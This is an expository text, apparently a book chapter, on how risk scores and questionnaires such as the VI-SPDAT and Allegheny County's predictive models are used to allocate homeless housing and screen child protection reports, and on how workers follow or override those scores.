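The English police officers who wanted a home for a rough sleeper had to ask housing services that had too little to offer. Staff in such services choose among people who nearly all need a place. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes an American county where the homes that become available can serve fewer than half of the homeless people, leaving more than a thousand people a year without a home.

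A homeless person's chance of a home always depends on who else is waiting, whereas a child protection screener can judge each report separately if there are enough investigators. If 100 people need a home and 20 homes come free, a worker who moves someone from 25th place to 15th also moves the person in 20th place out of the top 20. Better assessments can change which 20 people get the homes, but the other 80 still go without. False alarms matter less than in child protection, because hardly anyone on the list would be fine without help. The worst mistake is to house someone who could have coped for another year while someone lower on the list comes to serious harm.

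The AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks pairs of people, suits this task better than it suits screening, but it counts every pair equally. With 20 homes for 100 people, swapping the people ranked 15th and 25th changes who gets a home, but swapping those ranked 60th and 90th does not.

### Coordinated entry

OrgCode, a consulting firm that helped write the most common assessment form in the United States, recalls that communities used to give out help first come, first served, by luck, or as a reward for good behaviour. Since 2012, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required communities that receive its money to standardise their assessments and prioritise the most vulnerable people, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023). Canada introduced a similar requirement in 2022. Americans call the system coordinated entry, and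 Canadians call it coordinated access.

*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of allocating housing into four steps. People enter through a clear access point, such as a telephone line. Workers assess everyone in a standard way, use the results to decide who has priority, and match people to places as they become available. Most communities record the details in a shared database called a Homeless Management Information System.

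Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, describe how Allegheny County, whose child protection score appeared earlier, allocates housing to homeless people. A homeless person contacts a county office or meets outreach staff, and a worker confirms that the person is homeless and produces a score from 1 to 10. The score and circumstances such as disability, military service, domestic violence and chronic homelessness (long or repeated homelessness together with a disability) determine which programmes the person can enter. Permanent supportive housing offers a lasting home with a case manager, rapid rehousing offers less support, and transitional housing is temporary. A coordinator then puts the person on the waiting lists, and housing providers ask the county for a name when they have room.

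A high score does not guarantee a home. The county removes people from the list if staff cannot reach them every 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. People with the most chaotic lives probably lose their place under this rule more often than others. Some people are in hospital or jail when their turn comes, or turn the offer down. Cheng and colleagues note that workers have much less room to change a person's position than judges have at bail hearings, because the eligibility rules are strict. Workers' discretion is mostly in how they assess people and keep track of them.

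### How the VI-SPDAT turns answers into a score

For years, most American communities assessed homeless people with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions launched it in 2013 for a campaign to house 100,000 homeless people. It was free, and communities adopted it widely once they needed a tool for coordinated entry. According to the Housing Studies Association's *Racial equity demands bespoke homeless assessments*, it also spread to other English-speaking countries.

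The VI-SPDAT is a checklist filled in almost entirely from the person's own answers. *Street-Level AI* (2025) and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which test how language models judge and rank people, reprint its questions. The interviewer asks, for example, whether the person can wash and find food, takes prescribed medicines, has legal problems, or takes risks such as exchanging sex for money. Answers that indicate risk add points. One question asks where the person sleeps, and any answer other than a shelter, transitional housing or a "safe haven" adds one point, according to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023). *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that totals in Los Angeles ran from 0 to 17, and that people who scored 8 or more used to join a queue for permanent supportive housing, ordered by score.

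Two invented people show how the ranking can be wrong. Martin has schizophrenia and has slept in abandoned houses for two years. He eats from bins, has stopped taking his medicine and drinks heavily. He doesn't trust officials and tells the interviewer he is fine. Denise has lived in a shelter for two months. She has serious problems too, but she sleeps indoors, eats regularly and sees a worker she trusts, who has encouraged her to answer fully. The table uses 11 of the form's topics and gives one point for each risk.

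| Topic | Martin's answers | Martin's real situation | Denise's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps outside a shelter or similar programme | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long time without a stable home | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cannot meet basic needs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not take prescribed medicine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misuses painkillers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal problems | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning disability or other impairment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
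| Physical disability that limits housing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trauma led to homelessness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relationship breakdown led to homelessness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drink or drugs would make it hard to keep a home | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **9** | **8** |

Denise gets priority over Martin, although he is in more danger. Full answers would have put him ahead, but only by one point. The scoring adds up the answers and gives a painful knee the same weight as eating from bins. Even when people answer fully and honestly, the score reflects how many kinds of problem they have more than how bad any of them is.

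People like Martin hold back for several reasons. Many have had services disrespect them or break promises. Some don't realise how ill they are. The questions are also intrusive, and former clients in Allegheny's focus groups worried that a detailed 45-minute interview could retraumatise people. A person who says little may therefore be among those who most need a home.

### Reliability, race and the end of the VI-SPDAT

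A questionnaire is reliable if a person gets the same score whoever asks the questions, and valid if the score reflects what it is meant to measure. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) reports findings that answers to the VI-SPDAT may vary with the interviewer and that some of its questions may be unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brown and colleagues that found the tool poorly validated. Allegheny's own analysts found in the same year that it was poor at identifying the people at greatest risk, and that its scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

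The result on returns may be partly misleading. Clients with high scores were much more likely to get a place in a programme, which should keep them from coming back. This is another case of Heyman's inductive prevention paradox, in which help given because of a high score makes the score look wrong. The paradox probably does not explain the whole result, because the county's programmes took in only about one client in six.

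When a score did not fit a worker's own view of a client's vulnerability, workers sometimes assessed the client again to justify a particular service. Moon and colleagues report this finding from interviews that Naveena Karusala and colleagues published in 2019 as *Street-Level Realities of Data Practices in Homeless Services Provision*. Probation staff and some child welfare workers similarly adjust their answers to fit a judgement they have already made.

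A second assessment could be what Martin needs, since he may say more to someone he has met before. But raising one person's score moves others down the queue. Someone who loses a place may need housing just as much but have a worker who is new, overloaded or unwilling to bend the rules. Karusala's study shows that workers did bend the rules, but not how often, or whether the people they moved up were in more danger than the people they moved down.

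The strongest criticism of the VI-SPDAT concerned race. The National Alliance counts at least three studies that found unintended racial disparities in the tool's results. C4 Innovations' *CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019), produced with the organisation Building Changes, examined assessments in four communities. The City of Seattle's *System that apportions homeless housing is limiting access for people of color* reports that a study funded by Building Changes found the tool unfairly favours white people. In Allegheny, white clients scored 8.4 on average and Black clients 7.5. Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to get a place, so workers seem to have applied the scores evenly, but white clients got more places overall because they had higher scores.

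A difference in averages doesn't prove bias, since white clients could have been in more danger. Cheng and colleagues checked by rescoring the same people with the county's newer model, which uses official records. Black clients then averaged 6.5 and white clients 6.3. Among people in the model's top two bands, white clients had been more likely to get a place. However, the model is an imperfect check on the questionnaire, because one of the events it predicts is a stay in jail, which partly reflects whom the police arrest. One possible reason for the VI-SPDAT gap is that clients differ in how much they trust a caseworker with answers about drugs, sex and mental illness.

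In December 2020, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* announced that the firm wanted to phase out the VI-SPDAT. In a later statement, OrgCode explained that it was doing this because communities had used the form however they liked, few had moved to the improved third version, and arguments about the tool were distracting people from the work of housing the homeless. It agreed with critics that the form was not designed with racial or gender equity in mind. It said it had been advised not to use race or gender in the scoring because American fair housing law would not allow it.

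OrgCode rejected other criticisms. It had meant the form as a quick sorting step before a full assessment, which would also draw on observation, other professionals and records. Many communities skipped that assessment and let the score decide. This is a fair point about who was to blame, but it does not make the score better at ranking people. This use was also predictable, since communities needed a score for everyone, had little time, and could download the form without training. OrgCode says that giving it away so freely was "potentially a mistake".

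### Scoring from records in Allegheny County

In August 2020, Allegheny replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a predictive risk model developed by Rhema Vaithianathan's centre in Auckland. It consists of three smaller models, each estimating the chance of one outcome within a year: a stay in jail, a mental health admission to hospital paid for by Medicaid (the public insurance programme), or four or more emergency room visits. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The county groups these scores, adds them up and converts the total to a final score from 1 to 10.

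The worker presses a button, and the score is calculated from the county's databases instead of Martin's answers to a stranger's intrusive questions. Someone who has just moved to the area may have no record there, and someone fleeing domestic violence may have been unable to use services. Workers give these people a short questionnaire built from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted harm, and use the higher of the two scores.

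Cheng and colleagues compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change:

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a housing programme, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Entered a housing programme, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Average model score, after | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Took the backup questionnaire, after | 11.8% | 24.5% |

After the change, people with higher model scores became more likely to get a place, so the tool influenced who got help. Black clients now had slightly higher scores than white clients, yet white clients still got more places. Most of the remaining gap comes from the people who took the backup questionnaire, of whom 30% of white clients and 15% of Black clients entered a programme. Among everyone else, the rates calculated from the published figures were about 21% for white clients and 20% for Black clients.

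White clients took the backup questionnaire twice as often, largely because the county had less data on them. A second assessment can only help, because the person keeps the higher score. But white clients were also more likely to be chronically homeless, which gives priority under other rules. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the racial gap among people who took the backup questionnaire was no longer statistically significant. However, the gap did not shrink much, and there were only 399 of these assessments. The pandemic also changed housing policy in the same months. The model's lead developer is one of the study's four authors, which they disclose.

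Decision dependency causes a much smaller error in these training data than in the child protection example because far fewer people get help. Suppose that half of the people with identical records would end up in jail or hospital if they stayed homeless, and that housing halves this risk. If one in six gets housing, a model trained on all of them would estimate the risk at 46% instead of 50%. But the score still shows only who is in most danger, not who would benefit most from a home.

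### What workers and homeless people said

Kuo and colleagues do not name the county they studied, but its tool predicts the same three kinds of event as Allegheny's, from the same kinds of record. They interviewed four county workers who used the tool, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The interviews lasted 108 minutes on average. The researchers used comic strips to explain eight parts of the tool's design, such as which data it uses and what it predicts. Each strip had an empty panel so that people could suggest their own solution before they learned what the county had done.

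Many participants objected to the three events the tool uses: a mental health admission, jail and repeated emergency visits. All three cost the authorities money, and some participants suspected that the tool measured this cost and not the harm to the person. The events can also be misleading signs of need. County workers said that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. One worker, who said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need," described a person who visits every week for two years and then disappears into a tent, probably sicker than before. In the model's data, the missing visits look like an improvement.

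People had good reasons to avoid medical care. One man went to hospital in pain and left after staff searched him three times, apparently for drugs. A woman said that doctors assumed she wanted opioids and missed her cancer. Free clinics and medical outreach teams often don't keep records that the county could use. A non-profit worker thought that a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street was in more danger than someone who had been homeless for years, yet the young woman would score "like a zero or one". The model can detect harm only after it has led to official contact, so people may have to suffer harm before they qualify for housing.

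The same thing happened to a county worker's client who was much like Martin. He had schizophrenia and had spent two years in abandoned houses, and the tool gave him a 3. Both methods depend on a person's willingness to deal with institutions. Such a man might score low on the VI-SPDAT because he will not talk about his illness, and he may score low with the model because he avoids clinics.

The worker could ask for special priority for this man, but said it took hard work. Managers discouraged staff from using the backup questionnaire to correct a score. That questionnaire has the opposite weakness, since people who know what to say can do well on it, and one man who had got housing called himself "a really good test taker".

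Participants disagreed about whether the tool should consider race. A non-profit worker asked how a tool could be fair if it ignored discrimination, while a homeless man who identified as African American said that everyone has their battles and race should not count. Participants agreed more about their loss of influence. Service providers had been able to discuss changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year, but nobody consulted them after the model was introduced.

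These interviews are good evidence of how a score can go wrong, but not of how often it does. The workers remembered the cases that troubled them, and the sample was small and was recruited through the county and non-profit services. Participants worried most about people who avoid all services, and those people were probably missing from the study as well as from the data.

### Toronto's continuous assessment

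Moon and colleagues studied Toronto, which has avoided both the VI-SPDAT and predictive scores. Over three months, they interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for about 60 hours at eight services, including the central call centre, the street outreach team and shelters.

A person looking for a bed usually calls the centre first. The worker asks for a few details, such as name, date of birth, race, gender and accessibility needs, and looks for an available bed that fits, since shelters reserve beds for particular groups. Often there is none, so the person has to call again a few hours later. After 24 hours, the worker must ask the main questions again. If the person gets a bed, shelter staff carry out a longer intake interview about health, drug use, work and the reason for homelessness, and they classify the person's needs as low, medium or high. Outreach workers collect similar information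 from people who sleep outside.

The city tells staff to update the form whenever they learn something new. A client who refuses to name a next of kin on the first night may offer a friend's number months later. Staff saw the first interview as the start of a working relationship and did not much mind if some answers were untrue. When a client arrived from hospital, too weak to manage the stairs, and said they had no medical problems, the worker recorded none. This respected the client's choice and let them get to bed, and the worker expected a colleague to ask again later.

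Moon and colleagues explain why clients hold back information. Many distrust the system, and by the time they reach a shelter they may be hungry, exhausted and tired of questions. Shelters cannot see a client's records from other shelters, so clients get a fresh start at each one but have to answer the same questions again. Questions about race and gender annoyed people who, as a call centre supervisor put it, just wanted somewhere to sleep that night. One frustrated white man told a worker that he was Black, and the worker had to record it. Parents in child protection cases may gain something by cooperating, but Toronto had so few beds that full answers often made no difference for shelter clients.

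The records also depend on the shelter. Only two of the six shelters the researchers visited held intake interviews where others couldn't overhear. At another, the client sat in the lobby and the worker in an office, and they talked by telephone. Staff at two shelters wrote the answers on paper first, sometimes on outdated forms, and lost some of them when typing them up. When workers forgot a question, some went back to the client and others recorded that the client had not answered.

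All this makes the data a poor basis for prediction. A developer who finds two races or two medical histories for the same person has no good way of choosing between them. "No medical issues" may mean that the client was healthy, distrustful or tired. Answers may be missing because the interview took place in a noisy dining hall, so a model's predictions could reflect how a shelter conducts interviews rather than what its residents need. People who stay for months also give more information, so their files will show more problems than those of people who left after a night. A model trained on the updated files will use information that workers did not have when the person arrived, so it will perform better in tests than it could with new clients.

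Frontline staff could not be expected to prevent these problems. They collected the information to help the person in front of them, and most did not know how analysts might use it. Some asked the researchers why anyone needed to study the city's data practices when every client went through the same standard process.

The city's approach is called STARS, for Service Triage, Assessment, and Referral Support. It has three parts: the intake and triage just described, a check on which documents the person still needs to apply for housing, and an assessment of the support they will need once housed. The city developed STARS with Indigenous organisations, anti-racism committees, staff and people who had been homeless. They rejected separate risk scores because they thought these could be biased. Staff strongly supported STARS, unlike most of the tools described so far. Under this approach, a false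 answer on Martin's first night would not be final, provided he stayed in touch.

STARS depends on staff having time to build trust, and some shelters have far fewer staff per resident than others. Workers also differed in how they judged needs, and some gave no reasons for their ratings. Moon and colleagues looked only at the first part of STARS and did not interview homeless people, so the study cannot show whether clients trust the process or whether the right people get housing.

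Toronto also ranks homeless people. It puts members of certain groups on priority lists for housing, including Indigenous people, Black people, older people and chronically homeless people. The lists are transparent and easy to explain, but they do not help a worker choose between two people in the same group. The city's approach is better suited to working out what a person needs than to deciding who should go first.

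### What communities use now

No single tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT. OrgCode promised to support the third version until 2022 and had no plans for a successor. The Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness told communities they could keep their existing tools while they considered alternatives. Los Angeles has adopted a revised version of the questionnaire and now uses the score only to decide who is eligible, not to rank them. This removes the false precision of ranking a 12 above an 11, but people who score too low are still excluded.

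Allegheny has the best-documented predictive model. Kuo and colleagues say that Los Angeles, San Francisco and Ontario have also considered or introduced algorithms, and Moon and colleagues report that Ottawa and London, Ontario, are turning to AI to predict chronic homelessness. Such a forecast has a different purpose from Allegheny's score, because it could help a city step in before someone has been homeless for years. Other researchers are working on tools that help staff without ranking anyone. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a prototype interface that researchers built with shelter staff, and defines vulnerability as the degree to which a person needs community services, which is much broader than the chance of going to jail or hospital.

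American federal regulation requires communities to run a coordinated assessment of housing and service needs but lets each community choose its tool. A 2017 HUD notice adds requirements, including priority for the most vulnerable. The current legal disputes are about HUD's $4 billion Continuum of Care programme, which funds the places that people are queuing for. In June 2026, HUD issued funding terms that favour short-term transitional housing over permanent housing (National Association of Counties, *HUD Issues FY 2026 Continuum of Care Grant Notice*, 2026). The terms also limit the use of race-based factors in running the programme, so an American community that copied Toronto's priority groups could put its funding at risk.

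A court had already struck down an earlier HUD funding notice, from November 2025 (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *Five Ways HUD's Continuum of Care Funding Notices*, 2026). In September 2026, an appeals court let HUD go ahead with the new terms (Raymond, *Trump administration can proceed with homelessness program overhaul, US court rules*, 2026). A federal judge blocked them on 20 November (Raw Story, *Nearly 100,000 saved from the streets as judge blocks Trump admin move*, 2026; the headline figure comes from an advocacy group). The National Homelessness Law Center welcomed the ruling in *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026).

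If HUD eventually succeeds, workers will still have to put the most vulnerable people first, but will have fewer permanent homes to offer them. Kuo and colleagues heard about a similar mismatch, in which some people with the highest score, 10, had gone into rapid rehousing because it had more vacancies, although it gave them less support than they needed. A county worker said some had traumatic experiences there.

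## Following or overruling a risk score

A worker can follow a risk score, ignore it, override it on the record, or change the answers used to calculate it. The county worker who sought special priority for a homeless man with a score of 3 was trying to override the score. Staff who reassessed a client to justify a particular service were changing the answers.

Following a score is quick, and it treats people with the same records alike. Decades of research have found that statistical models usually predict better than experts, so a worker who knows nothing beyond what the model uses has little reason to depart from it. Ignoring the score is reasonable when it is irrelevant to the decision, for instance when the law requires an investigation. Otherwise, ignoring it wastes information and goes unrecorded, so the agency cannot tell whether the workers or the tool did better.

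Overriding a score takes more effort than changing the answers behind it, but an override records the score, the decision and the reason together, so someone can check later whether the score or the decision was right. Changing the answers may be the only way to help a client when nobody will approve an override. But the file then doesn't show that the official disagreed with the score, as happens when probation officers adjust their answers.

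### Broken legs and override rules

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should disregard the formula. The broken leg is decisive, easy to check, and too rare for the formula to have learned from past cases. Most facts that make workers doubt a score are weaker grounds for overruling it.

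Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. One family had a high score mainly because the report listed the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. This is close to a "broken leg" case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model leaves out. In another case the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, so the workers sent an investigator despite the score.

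Screeners also discounted high scores when they thought separated parents were reporting each other out of spite, since each new report can raise the score. This reason is weaker because it depends on a guess about the caller's motives, and a spiteful caller may still be telling the truth.

Agencies restrict overrides because workers may wrongly believe that a case is an exception the score has missed. When Allegheny introduced its tool, it labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of foster care. A supervisor could still close the report but had to document the reason. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a later version of the rules. A score above 17 triggers a "high-risk protocol" if at least one child is 16 or younger, and closing the report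 still requires a supervisor's approval. A score below 11 triggers a "low-risk protocol" if no child is under 12, but a screener can investigate such a family without anyone's approval. In both cases the screen shows the label without the score, so the worker cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

Other services restrict the grounds for overriding a score. American federal probation officers may override a risk level for certain policy reasons, including sexual offending, persistent violence and mental health problems, according to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*. The YLS/CMI, a checklist that many youth probation services use, allows overrides in "exceptional cases".

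Allegheny's workers knew of no official limit on overrides, but they believed there was an unspoken one. An analytics team discussed the override rate at monthly meetings, and some workers said they had followed scores against their own judgement to avoid being accused of not using the tool. The designers had meant the written reasons for overrides to make workers stop and think, but workers found them tedious and doubted anyone used them. Some who did get a reply felt it only explained why the score was right.

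These rules create extra work only for staff who disagree with the score. A supervisor who closes a high-scoring report has to write an explanation, while one who sends an investigator to a family based on an inaccurate score does not. An agency could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the worker followed the score.

### When the score was wrong

A technical fault let researchers see how Allegheny's workers responded to wrong scores. From August 2016 to the end of 2017, the county's database sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones for 11,802 reports.

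Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these choices. The agency opened a case for more than half of the families it investigated whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled as mandatory, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. The allegation may have justified some of these investigations, but the two rates are close. Below the mandatory range, workers showed little sign of noticing that a score was too high. This fits the fear of blame that also affected the teams in Douglas County.

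The workers may not have noticed the errors. They could open the family's true history in the county's database, and they had learned to screen reports without a score. Someone who read the history and paid little attention to the score would have made the same choices. But the workers did not ignore the tool entirely. After its introduction, the county investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. A "correct" score is also only the one the model would have given with the right data, and the model itself can be wrong about a family.

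De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who had never screened without the tool would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Less experienced workers might therefore be less likely to catch another fault of this kind, though matching the scores more closely does not make their decisions worse.

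### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if Allegheny had let the tool decide alone. They supposed that it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and close the other reports. The county then sent them better data, and they corrected their figures in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The corrected shares of children investigated are:

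| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, from a score of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap would have been more than twice as large if the tool had decided alone. Part of the difference comes from the cutoff of 15, at which the tool would have investigated about a quarter more children than the workers did. In the original data, that cutoff also produced the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cutoff in that range.

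The first two rows are almost the same, so the workers may have been deciding much as they had before, rather than correcting the tool. One of them, quoted in GroupLens' summary of the study (2022), said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Setting such records aside will tend to narrow the gap if Black parents are more likely to have them. But the model's weights already reflect how often families with such records had a child removed, so this is not a broken leg. A worker who discounts every old conviction is disputing the weights, which may be reasonable, but is not adding a new fact about the family.

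Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compare decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. The tool narrowed this gap by about 3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or almost half. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

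The conclusion depends on the assumption, supported by earlier trends, that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data show a drop of less than one point, but these data cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports.

The tool reduced the workers' racial gap even though its own was larger. The reduction was concentrated among high-scoring reports, where investigation is the default. Before the tool, workers had investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white families. The default raised both rates, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slightly larger increase for white children. A rule that applies to everyone above a cutoff can make treatment more equal among those people, even if the cutoff selects more Black families. Workers' overrides below the cutoff limit the effect of that imbalance.

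### Deferring to the machine, or following it when it fits

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when other information shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a problem because no warning light came on, and errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering a needless test because the computer recommended it. Time pressure and complicated tasks make both kinds of error more likely. But most of this evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could find. When people forecast human behaviour, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

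Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes and disregarding it when it does not. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this, and for a tendency to follow algorithms more than human experts, in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whichever source it came from.

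The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who did not favour the algorithm either and showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials were on their guard after a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public. It also does not show how much officials defer to advice in general, because people who relied too heavily on both sources would have produced the same result.

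Evidence from real decisions suggests selective adherence. The Douglas County teams, for example, accepted scores that matched their view and looked for faults in the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with clerical errors. The judges tended to accept a recommendation for a violent offence when the error made it too lenient, and to discount recommendations that were too harsh. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

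Thea Snow of the innovation charity Nesta described four ways of using a score in *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on the government's Supporting Families blog in England. A worker can ignore the tool, defer to it, combine it with expertise, or combine it with bias. Snow's invented social worker, Molly, takes a call about a child who has missed a week of school. The tool suggests low risk, but the mother sounds so erratic that Molly suspects acute psychosis and escalates the case. On another day, Molly escalates a low-risk report of shouting parents because she heard that morning about a child who died after similar reports. She uses expertise in the first case, but a vivid memory distorts her judgement in the second. Yet the record would show an override towards caution in both cases, and she could write a respectable reason for either.

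Snow then studied how practitioners in children's services used such tools. According to the slides for the resulting Nesta guide, *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm* (2019), more than a third ignored the tool, very few deferred to it, and bias persisted. Snow warns that the study was small, so the share who ignored the tool could be quite different elsewhere. But the findings suggest that an agency should check whether staff use a tool at all before worrying that they trust it too much.

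When a screener in Allegheny follows a high score because "someone's watching", the data look like automation bias, even though the screener has no particular faith in the tool. Training such screeners to be more sceptical would not help, because they already are. The agency would have to change how it counts and discusses overrides.

### Do overrides predict reoffending better?

Several studies of reoffending tools have tested whether risk levels predict better after officers adjust them. The largest, *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, used records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

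In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) found no improvement in prediction from overrides in American federal probation, nearly all of which raised the risk level. In *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, McCafferty found that both the original and the adjusted levels predicted reoffending in a sample of young offenders from Ohio, but the original levels predicted it better.

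*Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent and colleagues, 2022) offers a clue to the reason. Youth probation officers overrode the risk level for 10.8% of 1,259 young people. They were more likely to raise it when the young person had scored badly on criminal history, friends, personality or attitudes, all of which the checklist had already counted. The officers were apparently giving the same facts extra weight, not adding a fact that the formula had missed, such as the broken leg. They were also more likely to use overrides for people near the top of the moderate level, which looks like rounding up.

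An officer may override the score and raise a sex offender's risk level because a new sexual offence would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. In a sample of sexual offenders that Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied, 44.1% reoffended in some way, but only 3.73% committed another recorded sexual offence. If officers had raised the level for the whole sample, about 96% of the people affected would have had no such offence on record afterwards. A service might still choose to supervise the whole group more closely, but it should record that as a decision about the seriousness of the harm and leave the estimate of likelihood unchanged.

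An audit can show whether a service's overrides add information. Suppose that 100 people score low and an officer raises 20 of them to medium. If 2 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80 reoffend, the rate is 10% in both groups, and the officer did no better than choosing 20 people at random. If instead 6 of the 20 and 4 of the 80 reoffend, the rates are 30% and 5%, and the overrides found higher-risk people whom the score had missed.

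Overrides without information also make the levels less accurate. If another 100 people had originally scored medium and 30 of them reoffended, the medium group with the 20 extra people would have 32 reoffenders among 120. Its rate would fall from 30% to about 27%, closer to the low group's, which would stay at 10%. Of the 20 extra people, the 18 who did not reoffend would have been supervised more closely than their scores called for.

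Twenty overrides are too few to judge an officer by. Even if the people whose risk level the officer raised had a 20% chance of reoffending, twice that of the others, there would be about a one in five chance that no more than 2 of the 20 reoffended. A service would need to pool many officers' overrides and look separately at the rare ones that lower the risk level.

The audit has another weakness, which also affects the published studies. Raising someone's level usually brings closer supervision. If supervision halves the risk, the 2 reoffenders among the 20 might have been 4 without it, and the officer would have been right to worry. Closer supervision can also uncover offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which makes the override look better than it was. A service could get a cleaner comparison from cases where the officer raised the level but staff shortages kept supervision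 the same.

These findings do not carry over directly to predictive risk models. Probation officers fill in the checklist themselves, so the total already includes much of what they know. A call screener in Allegheny has more to add to the score, because the screener has heard the caller's full account and the model uses at most a broad category from it, such as neglect or a parent's substance abuse.

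The evidence on whether Allegheny's workers improve on the tool's accuracy is inconclusive. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision to close the report as accurate if neither happened. At first the tool alone seemed better, with 51.0% of decisions accurate against 46.5% for the workers. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. The measure is doubtful because an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and screeners are mostly trying to judge immediate safety.

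### Changing the answers

Allegheny tells its workers little about the model, partly so that they cannot enter information strategically to get the score they want. Workers have learned about it anyway by betting on scores before running the tool, and some calculate a score without one family member and then again with that person included. One worker avoided going "super crazy" when selecting types of allegation if the entries would raise the score unfairly. Workers have little room to influence the score this way, because most of the inputs come from saved records.

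Staff have much more influence over a score when they supply the answers themselves. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years at an agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin, observing 80 team meetings and interviewing 20 staff. Caseworkers there fill in the CANS, a form with 104 items about the needs and strengths of a child in foster care. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's care, but the state now uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose a foster home from level 1 to level 5, and calculate payments to foster parents. The CANS measures need rather than risk, but the person who fills it in faces the same kind of pressure.

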